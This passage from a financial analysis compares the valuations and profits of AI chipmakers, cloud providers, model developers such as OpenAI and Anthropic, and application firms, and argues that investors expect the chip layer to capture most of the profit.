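Chipmakers do. The table combines the companies' published results with recent prices, and the dates differ because the companies report at different times.

| Layer | Company | Value | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | $4.49 trillion, March 2026 | Net profit of about $120 billion, year to January 2026 |
| Clouds | Amazon Web Services | No separate price | Operating profit of about $46 billion, 2025 |
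| Clouds | Google Cloud | No separate price | Operating profit of about $14 billion, 2025 |
| Models | Anthropic | $2.2 trillion, December 2026 | Operating loss of $1.3 billion, first nine months of 2026 |
| Models | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion, November 2026 | Operating loss of $20.9 billion, 2025 |

Nvidia was worth about 37 times its yearly profit. At the same multiple, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need to earn about $92 billion a year to justify their combined value. Nvidia's price depends on growth too. If its profit stayed at $120 billion a year forever, it would be worth about $1.2 trillion at a discount rate of 10%, or 27% of its price in March 2026.

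Application companies are harder to compare because few of them sell only AI. In November 2025 investors valued Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, at $29.3 billion. Anysphere has had to buy models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with their programming tools, so the two companies could reduce its profits both as suppliers and as competitors.

Most of the chipmakers' income does not yet come from what final customers pay for AI. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about two thirds of that amount in a single quarter of 2026. Cloud companies and AI developers cover the difference with other profits, borrowing and sales of new shares. Cirrone and Chu (2026) note in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut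 buys time to pay down future AI bills* that the $81.3 billion Anthropic initially raised in its flotation covers about one year of its compute commitments.

The chipmakers' profits therefore depend partly on investors' confidence in the model makers. The sharp fall in Nvidia's share price on 4 December 2026, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, is consistent with this. Rolfes thinks a price war among models would not hurt chipmakers much, because it would increase usage while chips remained scarce. But scarcity also encourages customers to find other suppliers. In June, for example, Anthropic earmarked $34.5 billion of borrowing for Google-designed chips.

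Prices are more informative about how profit is split between layers than about which of two model makers will win, because a chipmaker and a developer can both succeed. Suppose customers pay a developer 100. The developer keeps 25 as profit, and 20 of what it spends on compute is profit for the chipmaker. If the developer negotiates the chipmaker's profit down to 10, its own rises to 35, and the total stays at 45. The new split changes the companies' relative values but not their combined value, which depends on the total.

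The prices in the table imply that investors expected Nvidia's owners to receive more than the owners of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, even though Nvidia's price is nine months older. A small part of Nvidia's value comes from products such as graphics cards for games, but not enough to explain the gap of about $1 trillion. Investors expect one company to take a very large share of the profits, at least in the chip layer.
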